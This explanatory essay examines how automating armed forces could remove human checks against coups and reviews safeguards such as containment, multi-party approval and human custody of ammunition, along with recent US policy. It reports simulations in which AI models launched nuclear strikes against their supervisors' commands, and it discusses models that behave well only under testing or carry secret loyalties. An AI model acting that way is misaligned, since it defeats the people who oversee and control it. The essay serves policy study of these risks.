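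For most dangerous materials, refusing an order that can't be confirmed is the better rule. A laboratory that has to wait a day for a pathogen loses a day's work, while a wrongful delivery may be impossible to reverse. At the other extreme, the crews of British missile submarines can fire without a code from outside. In the late 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet strike on the country's leaders would leave American weapons intact but unusable. That fear helped to inspire secret sharing, which would let a group of commanders unlock weapons together if they lost contact with the capital.

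If the telephones fail, a border depot might take a middle course, releasing ten rockets on a valid sealed code and keeping the other thirty until somebody confirms the order. If there is no valid code either, it should refuse, even though a loyal garrison might then have to fight without rockets. A government that finds this risk unacceptable can store some rockets with the garrison in peacetime, but a disloyal commander could then use them without asking the depot.

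## What happens to these checks when the forces are automated?

Rockets that leave a depot for an unlawful purpose still need people to transport, load and fire them. Any of these people can ask questions, delay or refuse. If machines take over their jobs, a plotter needs to deceive or recruit fewer people.

Torges set out this argument in October 2026. He describes an army as a network of nodes, which are people or machines that receive orders, break them into smaller ones and pass them down. An order to take an island becomes separate orders to steer a ship, prepare a landing craft and attack a particular target. The army can act as a whole because people at every level mostly obey, but they keep a little independence. An officer can question an order that does not match what the unit sees, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is clearly unlawful.

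Automation is removing that independence from the bottom up. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones that replace human wingmen who might have hesitated. A lead drone could next receive a general instruction, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divide the work among a swarm. If armies automate one layer after another, the only person left might be the one at the top. A hacker, a disloyal insider or an AI system with goals its makers did not intend could then gain control of the whole force through a single point.

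The danger begins well before that extreme, because a coup does not need the whole army. Forethought, the research organisation that published Torges's article, notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening.

Torges's argument does not require soldiers to be especially principled. Most officers in Naunihal Singh's study of coups backed the side they expected to win, so plotters had to convince them that the coup would succeed, a step that obedient machines would make unnecessary.

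### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from the experience of nuclear-armed states, which have long had to manage enormous force controlled by very few people. One of these, integrity of command, means acting only on genuine orders. It carries over easily to robots, because a drone can check a digital signature at least as reliably as a depot officer can.

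Containment limits how much of the force any one person or computer can reach, and avoids giving every part of the force the same weakness. A hacked computer or a disloyal colonel can still cause a catastrophe, but only with part of the force.

Soundness of command concerns the order itself. Several people might have to agree to it before the force moves, or subordinates might be able to refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

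Torges expects commanders to invest in containment as readily as in integrity because both protect their control, while checks on soundness usually need the consent of the people they constrain. But containment may be less popular than he suggests if it also applies at the top, because a president who can reach the robots only through several independent officers has given up some control.

### How widely should control be spread?

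Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to seize power. It suggests that junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would have to give orders through them. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together, but only on orders that several senior officials had approved. Bigger changes to the weapons' objectives could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

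The size of each officer's share matters a great deal. Suppose that an army has 100 robot units, that any 20 of them could seize the capital, and that each commander has a 5% chance of joining a plot or losing control to a hacker, independently of the others. The last column adds a 1% chance of a flaw that gives an attacker every unit at once. (All these figures are illustrative.)

| Commanders | Units each | Commanders a plot needs | Chance that enough are compromised | With a possible shared flaw |
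|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 2 | 10 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Dividing the force among five commanders makes a coup attempt more likely than leaving it with one, because each of the five still has enough units to carry out a coup. The other four could fight back, but that might mean a civil war. Dividing control lowers the chance of an attempt only when each commander has far fewer units than a coup requires.

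The shared flaw sets a floor of 1%, however many commanders there are. Forethought therefore wants several independent AI developers to supply the systems that design and pilot military robots. Buying from several manufacturers would not be enough if they all used the same company's AI.

If three of five senior officials had to approve the force's orders, and each had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three were compromised would be about 0.1%, assuming they shared no common flaw. But a president who appoints all five can choose loyalists. Judges are usually harder to replace, but a court would be far too slow to rule on every order in a war. A judicial veto seems better suited to decisions that allow some time, such as whether to send armed robots into the country's own cities.

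### Ammunition in human hands

Rules about who may command a robot usually depend on its software, which somebody may be able to alter. Human custody of ammunition does not depend on that software, so a hacker who has taken over every robot in a battalion still cannot fire rockets that are in a locked magazine.

Forethought suggests another safeguard, a hard-coded off-switch that people could operate remotely. Like withholding ammunition, it would not depend on an AI system behaving as its developers trained it to. But an off-switch works only if its signal arrives, so it could not disable a robot beyond radio contact, whereas a robot without ammunition stays unarmed until somebody brings it some. An enemy who learned to operate the off-switch could also disable an entire army.

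If the warhead is built into a drone, the depot must hold the whole drone. Some systems, such as air defences, have to stay loaded because an attack may come without warning. Those units should hold far less than a coup would need, for the same reason that each commander's share should be small.

Even unarmed robots could block roads or surround a ministry. They might also overrun the depot, so its staff need a way to raise the alarm and hold out until help comes from people or from robots under a different command.

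The check disappears if the army also automates the depot, because the machines that guard the ammunition might then obey the same person as the machines that fire it. The army has good reason to automate the depot last, since replacing a few storekeepers would save little money compared with replacing an infantry division.

### Weapons made in secret

A depot's checks cover only what it holds, and Forethought describes how someone might avoid existing stocks by building a new force in secret. Private armies have been hard to hide because building them takes many workers a long time, and any of those workers may talk. If AI systems could design weapons and robots could make them, those workers would no longer be needed.

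Forethought considers two kinds of people who might build their own forces. A head of state or senior officer might abuse the procurement system to equip a personal guard. The head of a dominant AI company might own so many factories and general-purpose robots that they could quickly convert them to military use. Both scenarios assume AI much more capable than that of April 2025 and factories that need almost no people, so they are much more speculative than the theft of existing rockets.

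The report proposes overseeing factories according to what they could produce, regardless of their stated purpose. A plant that makes delivery drones would need inspection if it could quickly and discreetly start making armed ones. Inspectors could also compare the materials a factory buys with the products it ships, much as nuclear plants account for uranium. This would greatly extend government power over ordinary industry, and the government might itself be building weapons in secret. Forethought therefore wants both the legislature and the executive to oversee military research.

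### Is there time for a human decision?

Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because people are slow to decide. In an April 2026 paper addressed to Congress, the American advocacy group ARI accepts that deciding faster gives a side an advantage. It also notes that defensive systems such as the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot have for decades been able to select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

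Older automated systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace what went wrong after an accident. Newer systems learn from examples, and can give wrong answers with high confidence when conditions change. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. It also argues that people who supervise fast machines end up approving whatever appears on the screen.

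ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. At that rate, one person could review at most 12 proposed attacks a minute, so a swarm generating 100 a minute would need at least nine reviewers. A reviewer may be able to stop an obvious mistake in five seconds, but could not contact headquarters in that time. The rule would also do little to prevent a coup if the plotter was a commander who could waive it.

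The need for speed is a much weaker objection to checks on the release of ammunition than to checks on each shot. An army usually issues ammunition hours or days before anyone fires it, so spending ten minutes on two approvals does little harm. Two officials can carefully approve the issue of 40 rockets even if nobody has time to approve each shot.

Jammed communications are a harder problem. ARI calls jamming the strongest military case for autonomy, because a drone that needs permission becomes useless when an enemy cuts its link. But jamming also means that nobody can recall a drone that is making a mistake. An approval given before departure can limit the damage by specifying an area, a type of target, an expiry time and an amount of ammunition. The drone could still attack after a ceasefire, because no order to stop could reach it, but only until the approval expired or the ammunition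 ran out.

### Competition with rivals

A government may accept all this and still fear that a rival will move faster. Torges thinks that once one country automates its forces, others may feel compelled to do the same. Forethought adds that in a crisis, leaders may see the risk of a coup as speculative compared with the threat from an enemy.

The pressure is already visible in Washington, where the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. He said war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same report cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

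The command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth told officials to prepare a path to establishing it by October 2027. The president could create it and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The army separately plans to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles and artillery so that units have them by fiscal year 2028. Two months after Hegseth's announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

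The Straits Times describes the command's job as building and providing autonomous systems for the whole military, which may not include directing them in battle. Even so, one organisation that shapes what every service buys could spread the same software, and any flaw in it, to all of them.

Competition puts more pressure on some safeguards than on others. Signed orders and varied suppliers hardly slow a battle, but keeping ammunition away from front-line units could lose it. A country under threat will probably abandon the slowest checks first. This is a reason to design checks that cause little delay, and to rely on strict custody mainly for units that are far from an enemy and close to the capital.

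### Should machines refuse unlawful orders?

If soldiers' reluctance has helped to prevent coups, one response to automation is to build machines that also refuse some orders. Forethought argues that military AI should follow the law and robustly refuse orders to break it. As of 2025, military systems followed instructions, and their human operators were responsible for using them legally.

It is hard to specify which orders a machine should refuse. In one of the report's scenarios, an army trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state without establishing which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what is lawful. A robot may know no more about an order's purpose than the depot officer does, and a leader could use AI to write a persuasive legal justification for it.

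Forethought tentatively suggests a narrower rule that would be easier to state, under which fully autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens at home. They could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection. Forethought acknowledges that this rule could have dangerous edge cases too, and recommends that many independent groups test the systems before any deployment.

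Machines that run the same model also tend to make the same decision, while soldiers can refuse individually. If 100 soldiers each had an independent 5% chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one would refuse would be over 99%. If 100 robots ran the same model, and that model had a 5% chance of refusing, there would be a 95% chance that none of them refused and a 5% chance that they all did. (These figures are illustrative, and real soldiers influence one another.) One soldier's refusal can delay a coup or alert others, though it may not stop the coup. A single error in the robots' model could make the whole force obey an unlawful order, or ignore a proper one during an invasion.

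Nobody can yet confirm from the outside which orders a model will refuse. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this with a Cold War arms treaty, under which inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. A model's code and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, offer no comparable signal. A model might also behave well only during testing.

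The article describes simulations in which some of twelve AI models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. Those models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and the strikes were only simulated, but the results suggest that a machine able to disregard bad orders may also disregard good ones. A machine's ability to refuse orders is useful as an additional safeguard, but until people can verify it, it is a poor substitute for human control of the ammunition.

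### What does American policy require?

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the 2023 version requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of such weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and rigorous hardware and software checks. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the agency that analyses American satellite imagery argues that the Pentagon should apply this standard to new AI models and does not need a new philosophy.

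The directive does not define "appropriate", and a weapon that allows human judgement may still operate without anyone exercising it. The quoted requirement also does not call for a second person's approval.

Sources differ on whether the 2023 directive's requirement for human judgement still applies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon AI memo in January 2026 had apparently removed it, but AP still described the directive as current in June.

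On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that AI systems in use should be "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear accountability. *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that the memorandum also requires annual reviews of AI guidance. As the deadline approached, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* argued that hard-coding human control would achieve more than a better definition of autonomous weapons.

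The deadline passed in early September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the government was reconsidering its own rules, one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, wanted its contract to rule out two uses of its AI: fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

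On 27 February 2026, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". AP says this designation is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using the company's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic sued. Its competitor OpenAI meanwhile signed an agreement that allowed "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch.

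Anthropic did not object to all military work. ARI cites press reports that American forces used Claude in the January raid in Venezuela and, as part of the Maven targeting system, in the war with Iran. Maven finds possible targets, and people decide what to do about them. The company objected to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Human Rights Watch supports that position because it expects such weapons to have trouble telling civilians from combatants, and because holding anyone responsible for their mistakes would be hard.

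The Pentagon argues that an elected government, acting within the law, should decide how its armed forces fight. A commander needs to know that a system will work in battle, whatever its manufacturer thinks of the war. Gokmen reports that NSPM-11 later addressed this concern by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that the armed forces rely on.

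Forethought's analysis partly supports both positions. The report recommends contract terms that restrict what governments may do with AI, because a leader who wants to misuse the army cannot change those terms alone. But it also says the heads of AI companies are the people most likely to give AI systems secret loyalties. A company that could switch off an army's robots would have power over that army without a mandate from voters.

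The dispute was about how to use AI in war and surveillance, not about coups, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons would also have kept people in the chain of command who could refuse an order. The other side's standard, "any lawful use", depends on who decides what is lawful, which is least certain during a coup.

### Could a leader simply remove the checks?

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but expects them to help anyway. Some people might attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity, and the safeguards would make those rarer. Others in government might also defend rules that protect their own influence. Measures that cost little would be harder to abolish, because a leader could not use their cost as an excuse.

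The report also relies on contract terms being hard to remove, but events in 2026 weaken that argument. The Pentagon could not force Anthropic to change its terms, but it could turn to a supplier that accepted different ones. NSPM-11 has since directed agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A contractual safeguard is therefore likely to last only if every capable supplier insists on it or Congress makes it law.

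A president could also order the ordnance office to hand its ammunition to a loyal robot unit. But that would take lorries, paperwork and probably several days, and many people would see it happening. Changing the list of people whose orders the robots accept could take seconds, and perhaps nobody would notice. Human custody of ammunition might therefore give Congress, the courts and other officers some warning, which would help only if they were willing to act on it.
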